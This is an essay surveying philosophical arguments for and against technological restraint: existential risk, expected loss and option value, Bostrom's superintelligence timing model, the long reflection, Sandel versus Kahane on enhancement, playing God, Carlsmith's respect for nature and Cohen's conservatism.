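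Toby Ord, Bostrom's co-author on the reversal test, gave the argument its best-known recent form in *The Precipice* (2020). He claims that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, by which he means foresight and patience as well as good judgement about ends. He estimates the chance that natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions will destroy humanity or its potential at about one in 10,000 per century. When he includes the dangers that people create, his estimate for the next hundred years rises to one in six. The one-in-six figure is a personal judgement, and others put the risk far lower. But even if it is a hundred times too high, most of the danger still comes from human power.

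### When progress lowers expected loss

The expected loss from an act is the chance of a serious mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose better science cuts the chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while greater power raises the damage from 1 unit to 100. The expected loss then rises tenfold, from 0.1 units to 1, even though the mistake is less likely.

Progress lowers the expected loss only when the chance of error falls by a larger factor than the damage grows. If the damage grows a hundredfold, for example, a 10 per cent chance of error must fall below 0.1 per cent. Some technologies probably meet this condition. A modern airliner carries perhaps a hundred times as many people as an early passenger plane, but it crashes so much less often that the expected loss of life on a typical flight is lower. Nobody has shown that the condition holds for technology in general, and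 step 2 of the short argument for ending restraint depends on something like that claim.

It might hold eventually, because damage has a ceiling. People who can already destroy everything they value cannot do more harm by becoming more powerful. From then on, any fall in the chance of error lowers the expected loss. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has built an economic model in which a society passes through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises the model as showing that faster growth can raise the danger in the near term and still improve the odds of long-run survival by shortening this period. Jonas's argument and the transhumanist one might then both be right, about different stages of history.

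But people take bigger gambles when the odds improve, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept an even greater risk. When safety techniques spread, each actor can use up the added safety by deploying sooner, so spreading them "may not always reduce existential risk".

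Expected loss also leaves out what people stand to gain. Suppose success was worth 1 unit under the old technology and is worth 100 under the new one, so that gains have grown as fast as damage. The old gamble had an expected value of 0.9 minus 0.1, or 0.8, and the new one has an expected value of 99 minus 1, or 98. Anyone who was right to accept the first has even more reason to accept the second. Greater power always seems to call for more care, but it calls for restraint only when care isn't enough. The tenfold rise in expected loss makes it worth spending ten times as much to prevent the mistake, but it is not by itself a reason to abandon the project.

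The average outcome is a poor guide, though, when a mistake would prevent anybody from trying again. If each new technology carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, each might look well worth the risk, but after 69 of them humanity would more likely than not be extinct. This is the best argument for treating Jonas's prohibition as nearly absolute. It applies to a civilisation that intends to keep taking such risks, and has less force against a single risk that would make later ones unnecessary, which is how many people see advanced AI.

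### The value of waiting

Suppose an irreversible act has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 80. Acting now gains 10 on average. If people could first learn which outcome to expect, they would act only when they expected the gain, so they would gain 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 50, minus whatever is lost through the delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay loses less than 40, even though acting now would also produce a gain on average.

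The economists Arrow and Fisher worked out this reasoning for a proposal to develop a wilderness, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Preserving a valley leaves open the option of turning it into a reservoir later, but flooding it is hard to reverse. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, when the developer may learn more about what the valley is worth. This holds even without risk aversion, as in the example above, where a loss of 80 counts as exactly 80.

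This reason for restraint depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, the three elements that the OECD lists in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If people can undo a bad result after losing only 10, acting now is worth 45, and waiting makes sense only if the delay loses them less than 5. If the act is irreversible but the available study is right only 80 per cent of the time, learning first is worth 32 instead of 50, and people should accept a delay that loses them up to 22. Someone who already knew the result would gain nothing by waiting.

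More powerful technology both weakens and strengthens the case for caution. Better instruments reduce uncertainty, which makes waiting less valuable. But greater power also increases what can be gained or lost. If both outcomes in the original example grow a hundredfold, waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is less than 4,000. Some inventions make acts easier to reverse, while others, such as a self-spreading organism, could make them much harder to reverse.

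Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result assumes "independent learning", meaning that information about the consequences of development arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Sometimes, though, people have to act to get the information. A town that wants to know how salmon respond to a dam on its river may have to build something on the river to find out. A small, reversible trial may then be sensible, if one is possible. If only the full, irreversible act would produce the information, nobody will get it by waiting.

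### The proactionary principle

Max More's main reply to the precautionary principle relies on this kind of learning. *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft that grew out of a 2004 summit held by his Extropy Institute, argues that people learn by acting as well as by anticipating, and that halting a technology also halts the experiments through which they would have learned to use it.

More criticized a strong form of precaution. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 recommends precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if scientists have not established the cause, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. More objected that people who apply such a rule imagine the worst that could happen if they act and assume that nothing bad will happen if they don't. Regulation can damage health by making people poorer. He thought a society that had always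 followed the rule would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. The objection has less force against the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures.

The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under its rules, decision makers should count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms and judge natural and technological risks by the same standard. These rules work well for cases like pesticides, where a ban may lead to deaths. They work less well for the dangers that worry Jonas and Ord. More would consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". A 1 per cent chance of enormous damage might fail that test, even though its expected loss can be ten times that of the more probable accident.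 He also gives known threats precedence over hypothetical ones and immediate threats over distant ones. Human extinction has never happened, so no precedent can show that it is a known threat.

Other parts of More's proactionary principle would support a more cautious answer. He wants measures to be proportionate to the probability and magnitude of the harm, which is close to basing them on expected loss, and he gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. Someone who took those two clauses seriously could accept most of the principle and still want to go slowly with anything that might end civilisation.

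How much anyone should know before acting may also depend on whose interests count. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) discusses fossil fuel production, where companies receive the benefits but do not bear the full burden of contamination. Learning by acting is attractive to an experimenter when other people suffer most of the harm from failures, but people who drink the local water have more reason to want certainty first.

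### What delay costs

Anyone who counts lost opportunities should presumably count the largest ones. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. If about ten billion people could live around an average star, the local supercluster of galaxies could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible might conclude that technology should advance at full speed.

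Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should put the safety of technological advance before its speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most about 1 per cent of the available time. An increase of one percentage point in the chance of ever reaching them is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. This argument supports Jonas's policy, even though Jonas distrusts grand hopes and the argument is powerful only because the hope behind it is so grand.

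The conclusion changes for someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Those people will not live for ten million years unless technology helps them soon. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out that balance for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a recent book that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded and cured ageing. Building it at once then raises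 their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success would give them only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure applies to a choice between now and never. Bostrom also asks how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. In his basic model, another year of research is worthwhile as long as the benefit of reducing the risk of catastrophe outweighs the loss from that year's ordinary deaths. Under his formula, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 19 per cent. That takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent, and a little over nine years from 50 per cent. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, they should wait until it falls to about 3 per cent. If research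 is very slow, the model favours acting early because waiting barely reduces the risk.

More elaborate versions of the model usually favour a short pause at a late stage, when researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also says that he set aside the question of what timing would be best for future generations and might never analyse it.

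That omission matters a great deal because, by his own earlier argument, future generations would favour safety almost without limit. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Another objection is to how the model adds up lives. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement under the model, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. The surgery comparison also obscures the question of consent, since a patient who chooses an operation risks only his own life and not the lives of people who refused it.

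One of Bostrom's results suggests that some technological advances could strengthen the case for caution. If doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people would live longer and lose much less by waiting for superintelligence, so it would be reasonable to be more patient. He imagines a treatment that within five years would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. Fifty years of additional safety research would then expose people to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does today.

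### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed delay on a much larger scale. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then spend a long period, perhaps many centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before it does anything irreversible on a cosmic scale. MacAskill discusses the same idea, the "long reflection", in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ordinary life would continue during this period. People could still cure diseases and end poverty, but they would postpone decisions that would permanently settle humanity's future.

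The proposal applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about uncertain facts to uncertain values. People today disagree about what makes a life good and whose lives count, and a civilisation that spread one mistaken answer across the galaxy might never be able to correct it. By the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, a century of reflection would be worth the delay if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in ten million. On this view, even a civilisation that had eliminated every threat to its survival would have a reason to wait.

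The case for waiting is weaker for people now alive, most of whom would die before a long reflection finished. Ord can answer that medical research need not stop during the reflection. But if the quickest cure for ageing required a superintelligence that might itself determine the future, it would be hard to separate the decisions that can go ahead from those that should wait.

Fisher and Hanemann's point about independent learning also applies here, because the value of waiting depends on people learning something while they wait. Centuries of discussion may not settle moral questions the way experiments settle scientific ones. People have often changed their minds about how to live by trying something or watching others try it. A long reflection would therefore have to allow many experiments while somehow preventing any of them from becoming permanent.

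The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a very powerful global authority could stop every group from spreading into space or changing itself irreversibly, and that such an authority might never allow the reflection to end. Bostrom similarly worries that a ban on advanced AI could require a strong apparatus of control and turn a temporary halt into a permanent one. Ord is more hopeful about such agreements. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. But banning one technology would be a much smaller undertaking than postponing every irreversible decision for centuries.

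Even without a tyrant, people might keep putting the decision off. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". This could happen even if everyone is rational, because those in charge may always have decades left to live and good reasons of their own to wait a little longer. MacAskill himself doubts that the world will ever manage a complete long reflection. He recommends a looser arrangement in which the world keeps its options open, tries out different ways of living and makes it hard for any one set of values to take over too soon.

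## Sandel's objection to mastery and Kahane's reply

Jonas, Ord and Bostrom recommend caution because people may make a mistake they can never undo. The political philosopher Michael Sandel has an objection to control that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, a paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, he asked readers to imagine a steroid that was safe and available to every baseball player, so that nobody gained an unfair advantage. He thought something about using it would still be troubling.

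In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), Sandel found that none of the usual complaints about enhancement fully explained his unease. Genetically altered athletes might have an unfair advantage, but some athletes have always had better genes than others. If rich parents bought extra height for their sons, the government could subsidise the treatment for everyone else. A clinic in Virginia sorted sperm so that couples could choose a child's sex without discarding embryos. It accepted only couples who wanted to balance the sexes in their families, which made it hard to accuse them of prejudice against girls. Sandel also rejected the complaint that parents who design a child take away its freedom, because no child chooses its own genes. He concluded that the fault lay in the parents' attitude, "their drive to master the mystery of birth".

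Sandel thinks people should regard life as a gift. He means that their talents are not wholly their own doing, and that not everything in the world is there for them to use as they please. He borrows the phrase "openness to the unbidden" from the theologian William F. May; the unbidden is whatever happens without anyone choosing it. He thinks parenthood teaches this openness better than other relationships do, because people choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities but have to take their children as they come.

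Sandel accepts that parents can treat a sick child, since medicine lets the child's natural capacities flourish, and he thinks they have a duty to develop the child's talents. He draws on May's distinction between accepting love, which affirms a child as it is, and transforming love, which seeks the child's improvement. May thinks each corrects the excesses of the other, and Sandel complains that ambitious parents now transform too much and accept too little. He concedes that engineering a musical child is similar in spirit to drilling one with lessons, tutors and exam courses, but he sees this as a reason to worry about the drilling.

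Sandel intends this as an independent reason for restraint. Better knowledge would not weaken it, because a parent who could predict exactly what each gene would do might be more intent on mastery than one who was guessing. Greater power would not weaken it either. Moral improvement is more complicated. If the wish for mastery is a vice, a morally perfect agent would not have it and would show restraint without effort. The theologian Paul Ramsey seems to have held this view. According to de Castro and Alvarez in *Playing God*, he said that people should not play God before they have learned to be human, and that once they have, they will not want to.

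### Humility, responsibility and solidarity

Sandel expects people who can specify their children's traits to lose some of their humility, because they will get used to having what they ordered and find it harder to live with anything else. He also expects people to be held responsible for more. A basketball coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short. Sandel reports that on some professional teams, players already criticised team-mates who took the field without amphetamines for "playing naked". Parents could not escape this burden by declining to use the technology, because once others were choosing their children's genes, people could blame them for leaving their own child's to chance.

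Sandel's argument about solidarity begins with insurance. Healthy people end up paying for the sick partly because nobody knows in advance who will be which. If a genetic test could predict everyone's medical future, people with good genes would leave the pool and premiums would rise sharply for the rest. Knowledge would then do harm that ignorance had prevented, which is a difficulty for anyone who treats ignorance simply as a defect to cure. A government can repair the damage by making everybody join the pool or by forbidding insurers to use the tests. But Sandel is more concerned about how successful people would come to feel. If they think of their talents as luck, they have a reason to share what those talents earn. If they come to think of themselves as self-made, he fears, they will see the poor as unfit rather than unlucky. He returned to this theme at length in a later book, *The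 Tyranny of Merit*, according to a profile by the British think tank Theos (2020).

One weakness in the argument is that an enhanced child would not be self-made. A girl whose parents bought her perfect pitch would have earned it no more than a girl who inherited it, and she would have as much reason to share the rewards. Sandel's fear makes more sense when applied to adults who enhance themselves, and to how people might regard a child whose parents could have paid for an advantage but didn't.

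### Kahane's reply

In *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), Guy Kahane argues that Sandel misunderstands both mastery and the unbidden. He first distinguishes two senses of "unbidden". If a speaker cancels at the last moment, the cancellation is unbidden relative to the organisers, although the speaker chose it. An event is absolutely unbidden if it happens independently of anyone's agency. Such an event need not be a surprise, since the sun rises every morning and no one on earth chose that.

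Kahane argues that if God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden, because some agent is ultimately responsible for everything that happens. A believer may then have a good reason to leave things to chance. Members of the Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether a couple should marry. They believed that the lots expressed God's will, so in their view they were deferring to someone who knew better, as a patient defers to a surgeon.

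Without God there is nobody to defer to. People are more likely to get a good outcome if they control it and aim at the good than if they leave it to chance. Leaving it to chance would suggest that the outcome does not really matter to them. Kahane therefore thinks that people who do not believe in God should start with a presumption in favour of mastery.

But people sometimes resort to chance because something matters. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may toss a coin, because choosing between them would imply that one life was worth more. Kahane can reply that he recommends mastery only where it is permissible, and that ranking the patients may not be permissible. But then anyone who uses the presumption to defend designing children must first show that choosing between possible children is permissible, which Sandel would dispute. Sandel's argument also does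 not need anything to be absolutely unbidden, since a father can learn humility from his son's unexpected character as long as the father did not choose it, whether or not God did.

Sandel ends his essay with the fear that mastery will leave people "with nothing to affirm or behold outside our own will". Kahane thinks this describes wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit on what one wants, like Satan's in *Paradise Lost*. Mastery is different, because people can master only what lies outside their will, and in trying they usually discover how much it resists them. Anyone who aims to produce something good also accepts a standard that she did not invent. Parents who select an embryo for the future child's welfare are trying to serve that child. Kahane suggests that if they wanted to assert their arbitrary will, they would pick a random set of traits, but natural reproduction already produces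 one.

People would also always have something to behold outside their will. Kahane regards complete mastery as incoherent, not merely out of reach. Nobody can create themselves, change the past, make two and two equal five or turn a bad thing good by wanting it to be good. Even the limited mastery that genetic selection offers would give parents only probabilities, because genes interact with one another and with an unpredictable environment.

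Kahane then considers what people might do if they wanted more of the unbidden in family life. A lottery could decide who marries whom. The state could make contraception compulsory but give it random flaws, so that a couple could always conceive but never know when. A more thorough genetic lottery could make it impossible to guess whether a child would be tall or short, black or white. He trusts that nobody thinks parents and children have a worse relationship because societies don't do these things.

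Kahane finally argues that protecting the unbidden is itself an exercise of mastery, because anyone who bans a technology to preserve the role of chance has chosen how much chance there will be. He suspects that opponents of enhancement do not much value unpredictability itself but want to keep the kind they are used to, and that their opposition may come from a fear of losing control over the future.

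### How far the reply succeeds

The marriage lottery is a good objection to someone who wants as much chance as possible, but Sandel wants a balance between accepting and transforming. He isn't defending present habits either, since he thinks parents already control too much. But he gives no way to tell where the balance lies. If a child has too many tutors, for example, "openness to the unbidden" does not settle how many would be about right.

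The charge that protecting the unbidden defeats itself also proves less than it seems to, and Kahane says only that such protection comes close to defeating itself. A walker who chooses to leave her map at home may still come across a village she did not expect. The charge has more force against a legal ban, which also denies control to people who want it.

Kahane's argument that mastery can never be complete is not much help with people who stop noticing its limits. His own example is a spoiled child who gets everything he wants right away and loses sight of the fact that his control over the world is as limited as anyone else's. Kahane grants that modern technology could have a similar effect on adults, and says people should guard against it by changing shallow attitudes directly, without forbidding the technology. But parents can rarely cure a spoiled child by explaining that life is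 full of limits, and usually have to stop giving him everything he asks for.

Genetic selection may still be a poor example of this danger. Kahane points out that in vitro fertilisation is unpleasant, demanding and uncertain, and that parents learn more about the unbidden from a child's developing will than from the colour of its eyes. The worry applies better to technologies that satisfy wishes immediately and with little effort.

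A more serious gap is that knowledge and power are not enough to justify Kahane's presumption in favour of mastery, because people's aims also matter. Kahane says, in brackets, that control makes good outcomes more likely only "so long as we aim at the good". He admits that some parents will use reproductive technology in shallow and misguided ways, and that the technology will not improve anyone's character. For an agent with bad aims, the presumption should be against mastery. A dictator who wanted more obedient subjects would do less harm by leaving their genes to chance. Reasonable aims can also produce a bad result when people pursue them separately. Sandel describes a hormonal arms race that could follow if parents each sought a taller son, in which families spend a great deal of money and the boys end up no taller relative to one another.

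Kahane also accepts at least one independent reason for restraint. He says that people often have reason to limit their own mastery so that others can make their own choices, "for good or bad". A father, for example, has this kind of reason to leave his daughter's career to her. Kahane disagrees with Sandel about whether people should similarly leave things to chance when doing so would not respect anyone else's choice.

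### Hauskeller's defence of giftedness

Leon Kass dislikes enhancement as much as Sandel does, but he objects that nature also gives people smallpox and cancer, so they cannot learn from the idea of a gift what to accept and what to fight. Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, replies that Kass has confused the given with the gifted. A gift is something good that the recipient had no right to and might easily not have received, so a healthy body can be a gift but smallpox normally can't. A gift also creates an informal obligation to look after it and to give something in return, though not necessarily to the same person. For example, children cannot repay everything their parents do for them, but they may do as much for children of their own.

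Under Hauskeller's definition, Sandel does not have to welcome smallpox. But the definition makes giftedness less useful as a guide, because people must know what is good before they can recognise a gift.

Arthur Caplan objects that gifts require a giver and that nature is not one. Hauskeller answers that people can be grateful for their eyesight without being grateful to anyone, because they know they have been lucky. He thinks this general gratitude is more basic than gratitude to a particular person, since nobody could be thankful for a present unless they could already appreciate an undeserved good. A review in Commonweal suggests a more modest secular reading, that calling a talent a gift may mean only that it is beyond people's control. That is easier to accept, but a talent would then stop being a gift once technology brought it under control, and Sandel would lose his reason for objecting.

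Hauskeller also thinks critics have misunderstood whom enhancement harms. It may benefit everyone who receives it and still harm the people who pursue it, because they lose the ability to appreciate what they have. He regards pursuing it as unwise, not immoral. His best example is a passage in which Bostrom looks forward to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Someone who thinks like this, Hauskeller argues, has begun to hear Mozart as potential Muzak. Such a person may not be satisfied with the new music either, since something better will always be possible.

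Hearing about a friend's better holiday can make us enjoy our own less. But people who discover Bach do not generally stop enjoying folk songs. Hauskeller himself insists that Mozart's music is good in itself and not just by comparison. If so, it would still be good in a world that had better music, and an enhanced listener with sound judgement could recognise that.

### Whether the harm is only a side effect

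Bostrom and Savulescu reply that Sandel is worried about "a contingent and speculative psychological effect". They imagine a woman who uses enhancements but understands clearly that without nature, God or luck she would be nothing. They joke that the American drug regulator could make manufacturers warn on memory pill labels of constipation, dry mouth and loss of openness to the unbidden.

If they are right, researchers could study the loss of openness as they study any other side effect, and some people might be immune. There is little evidence so far. According to a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Sandel has not even shown that the people he criticises have a drive to mastery. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose objection Hauskeller discusses, argues that a desire for mastery does not normally motivate people who promote enhancement, and that a bad motive would not make their actions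 wrong in any case.

Hauskeller replies that Sandel means a habit of mind that pervades a whole culture and that people can fall into whatever their motives. Kamm also suggests that enhancement would reduce the need for solidarity because fewer people would be badly off. Hauskeller answers that solidarity is part of what makes life worth living, and that people would be lonely without it even if nobody needed help. This shows that losing solidarity would matter, but not that enhancement would cause the loss. A culture might adopt enhancement and stay grateful, and an agent whose gratitude was completely secure would have nothing to fear. So most of Sandel's case would still hold if people were no longer ignorant or incapable, but it depends on a moral weakness, the tendency of people who get their way to become proud and ungrateful.

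One of Sandel's examples is harder to explain as a side effect. Suppose scientists altered hens kept in small cages so that they no longer wanted to roam, which would make them less frustrated and lead them to lay more eggs. Many people would find this disturbing even though the hens suffered less. One explanation is that the farmer should have opened the cages instead. But if altering the hens is wrong in itself, it would be wrong even for a farmer who remained humble, perhaps because people should respect the kinds of creature that already exist.

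Sandel's own explanation is that even animal life is a gift, and people must not master it without limit. He ends the paper by suggesting that people may have to choose between giving up their unease and finding a way to "the re-enchantment of nature". Kahane takes a similar remark elsewhere in Sandel's work as a sign that Sandel does not really believe he can separate his argument from religion.

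### The charge of playing God

People often express their unease about mastery by accusing scientists of playing God. Coady reads the phrase in secular terms, as a complaint about overconfidence, so it gives a reason for restraint only when people are overconfident. The complaint can also apply to the clergy. Bostrom and Savulescu quote Coady as saying that people who believe they know God's purposes may be especially open to the temptation to play God.

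Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*, turns a similar reading into a procedure. God is by definition all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, so people play God when they act as if they were too. Mizrahi would ask of any new technology whether it could get out of control, whether it could have unforeseen consequences and whether people could misuse it. The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the case for not using it until people understand the dangers better. The answers may also show how to reduce the dangers. If misuse is the only one, for example, new laws are likely to help more than safety engineering.

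Someone could misuse a bread knife, so the questions are of little use unless people also ask how likely and how bad the harm would be. Mizrahi denies that this is an argument from consequences, on the ground that it compares human beings with God. But the comparison matters only because people may cause harm that God would not. The philosopher John Weckert, whom Mizrahi criticises, seems closer to the truth. He thinks that people play God when they extend their control beyond what they can competently manage, and that the phrase then adds nothing to an ordinary risk assessment. Vallor, in *Knowing what to wish for*, bases her own charge of hubris on Aristotle's idea of prudence, the virtue of judging well how to act. Prudence is also a kind of competence, though probably harder to acquire than technical skill.

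Mizrahi cites Sandel for a secular argument about playing God. But Sandel intends his objection to apply even to enhancements that are safe and available to everyone, so he would object to some technologies that pass Mizrahi's test.

Other versions of the charge concern authority. In a paper for the United States National Bioethics Advisory Commission that de Castro and Alvarez quote, Courtney Campbell listed five things people may mean by the charge. Three are that people cannot foresee outcomes, cannot control them and tend to favour themselves. The other two are the beliefs that people should not probe the mysteries of life and that they have no authority over when a life begins or ends. Technology could reduce the three human failings, but it would not confer authority, because being able to do something well does not give a person the right to do it.

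This kind of objection does not have to be religious. De Castro and Alvarez discuss officials who add fluoride to the water supply without the knowledge and consent of the people who will drink it. They call this unacceptable manipulation, even if the officials mean to benefit everyone. Even if the officials are right that fluoride is good for teeth, they should not make the decision alone. This is an independent reason for restraint, close to the respect for other people's choices that Kahane accepts.

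It is less clear whose authority is at stake when no other people are involved. Mizrahi quotes an American who told a 2018 Pew survey that "we have no right to bring animals back" from extinction. He takes the speaker to mean that it would be a bad idea, although the speaker talks about rights. A believer can answer that the decision belongs to God. Someone who puts nature in God's place has more difficulty. Weckert notes in *Playing God* that human beings may be part of nature, in which case whatever they do is natural. Kirkham, in *‘Playing God’ and ‘Vexing Nature’*, suggests that an old tradition of virtue ethics, in which natural things have purposes, still influences popular opinion a good deal. Kahane finds such a view implausible without God, since natural selection favours whatever reproduces, whether or not it is good.

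Even believers have to decide how much authority God has kept for himself. Coady describes three Christian traditions, which see human beings as rulers of nature, as stewards who preserve it, or as God's partners in continuing the work of creation. He finds some truth in all three. A Christian who emphasises the partnership could regard some genetic engineering as part of that work.

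## Respect for what exists and pleasure in what is not controlled

Kahane suspected that Sandel could not separate his objection to mastery from religion. Joe Carlsmith tries to explain a related restraint without relying on God. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he said he would like there to be a perfectly good God underneath everything but does not think there is one. He regards smallpox as simply bad and wants people to do more things like eradicating it. Yet he worries that people who think this way may stop seeing something that Le Guin's wizards could see.

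Carlsmith calls this attitude "green", after one of the five colours in the card game Magic: The Gathering, which some players use to classify what motivates people. In his version, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. He finds no single word for green, but associates it with nature, tradition, humility and a readiness to let things be. Explaining restraint by ignorance translates green into blue, explaining it by moral rules translates green into white, and explaining it by incapacity translates green into black. Carlsmith thinks all three translations are only partly right. A person can know the facts and still not be "attuned" to what matters, or obey the moral rules and still lack respect. And people often enjoy what they cannot control, rather than merely putting up with it.

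### The redwood and the alien

Carlsmith's main example of respect concerns an ancient redwood that somebody casually cuts down for lumber. This seems wrong to him, and he considers the reasons a moral philosopher might give. The forest may yield a new vaccine, but he doesn't think about that when he stands in front of the tree. Other people love it, but he would still want to know why. Many animals may depend on it, but wild animals suffer so much that he hesitates to rest a simple argument on their welfare. He does not think of the tree as conscious, and saying that it has rights seems strained. Even so, he believes people should not do whatever they like with it.

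Carlsmith's argument by elimination depends on a complete list of reasons, and one reader of the essay proposed a reason he had left out. The reader argued that people should not destroy ancient redwoods without a good reason, because the trees are rare and take many human lifetimes to replace. If redwoods were the most common plants on earth, this reader would happily use them for lumber. This reason for caution would disappear if someone invented a way to grow a 2,000-year-old redwood in a week. Carlsmith suspects that he may care about the tree because it is big, since he would probably not write the same way about an equally ancient patch of lichen.

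His other main example is an emissary from an alien civilisation, billions of years old, who has fought in interstellar wars and understands reality far better than any human. Carlsmith would be afraid of it and wonder what it wanted and what he owed it. But he thinks he should also approach it with humility and try to learn what it made of him, much as a sensible child behaves towards adults. This doesn't mean approving of its values, which might be terrible, and he does not recommend worship or obedience. In his Stanford lecture, Carlsmith recalled Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears and was eaten by one.

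The emissary is a weaker example than the redwood for testing whether advanced technology would remove the case for restraint. Because the emissary knows more than we do, much of our respect could be deference to someone better informed, and we would lose that reason for respect if we caught up. A better test is how the emissary should treat us, or how very powerful people should treat a tree that knows nothing and cannot resist them.

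Carlsmith finds the idea that people can learn from nature what to respect one of the least convincing parts of the outlook, although it would make the redwood's claim easier to explain. Nature includes ants that raid other colonies, carry off the young and raise them as workers. More fundamentally, everything people do is also part of nature, so an appeal to nature cannot help anyone choose between protecting a forest and manufacturing styrofoam. And if a redwood deserved respect because it had survived so long, cutting it down would be enough to refute the argument.

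Carlsmith adds that people who refuse to take guidance from nature usually still trust their own deepest values, which nature also produced. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to trust nothing natural, but it does not show that a tree deserves respect. He admits that he cannot say exactly what this respect consists of, and that there may be no version of it that is both coherent and compelling.

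### Cohen's defence of existing things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something of greater value. Michael Otsuka, who edited Cohen's papers after his death in 2009, explains in his *Editor's Preface* that Cohen wrote the essay after someone proposed that All Souls College, Oxford, where he was a professor, accept outside money. Others persuaded Cohen that readers would mock a socialist for defending such a privileged place, so in one version he substituted a fictional college, which Otsuka changed back to All Souls.

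Suppose people could demolish All Souls and build a better college in its place. Cohen thinks they would have some reason not to, simply because All Souls is valuable and already exists. He distinguishes this from the reason particular people may have to keep something, such as an old teddy bear, because of their history with it. He also discusses, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given, which is close to Sandel's view.

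Cohen's bias differs from the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord tried to expose with their reversal test, because he can judge the alternatives accurately, agree that the new college would be better, and still want to keep the old one. It also applies only to things that have value, so it gives no reason to keep smallpox or a bad electricity contract. If All Souls had been a different college, Cohen would presumably have defended that one. But parents who had conceived a month later would have loved a different child, and this does not make their love for the child they have a mistake.

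Carlsmith, who discusses Cohen in an appendix, finds a similar attachment in people's grief for the northern white rhinoceros. The last male, Sudan, died in 2018, leaving two females that cannot bear young. His keepers cried, and visitors still come to see the females. People don't grieve in the same way for species that might have evolved but didn't.

Bader (2013) reviews *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which Cohen's essay appears, and works out what the bias implies. Suppose All Souls is worth 10 units, and existing gives it 3 more. People should then replace it only with a college worth more than 13. Bader's first difficulty is that a new college would also gain 3 units once it existed. If it was worth 12, people looking ahead would lose 13 and gain 12, but looking back they would have lost 13 and gained 15. They should therefore regret the plan in advance and be glad of it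 afterwards.

A second difficulty appears if they could also build a college worth 14. Only that college, not the one worth 12, would justify losing All Souls. But if they build the worse one anyway, its value also rises to 15 once it exists, and they have reason not to replace it with the one they should have built. This is odd but perhaps not absurd, since a couple can think they were unwise to have a child at nineteen and still not wish for a different child.

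Bader's third difficulty is harder to accept. If good things count for more because they exist, bad things may too. An existing slum worth minus 10 would then count as minus 13, and replacing it with a slum worth minus 12 would look like an improvement. Once built, the new slum would count as minus 15, so a slum worth minus 14 would look better still. A city could keep making such replacements until it was unbearable, and each one would count as an improvement. Cohen could say that his bias applies only to good things, but he would have to explain why.

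Bader suggests the trouble comes from treating existence as extra value. If a thing matters in itself and not merely as a container of value, then counting it as more valuable does not capture why it matters. He thinks a more promising view is that existing things have a status people should respect. This is close to what Carlsmith feels about the redwood.

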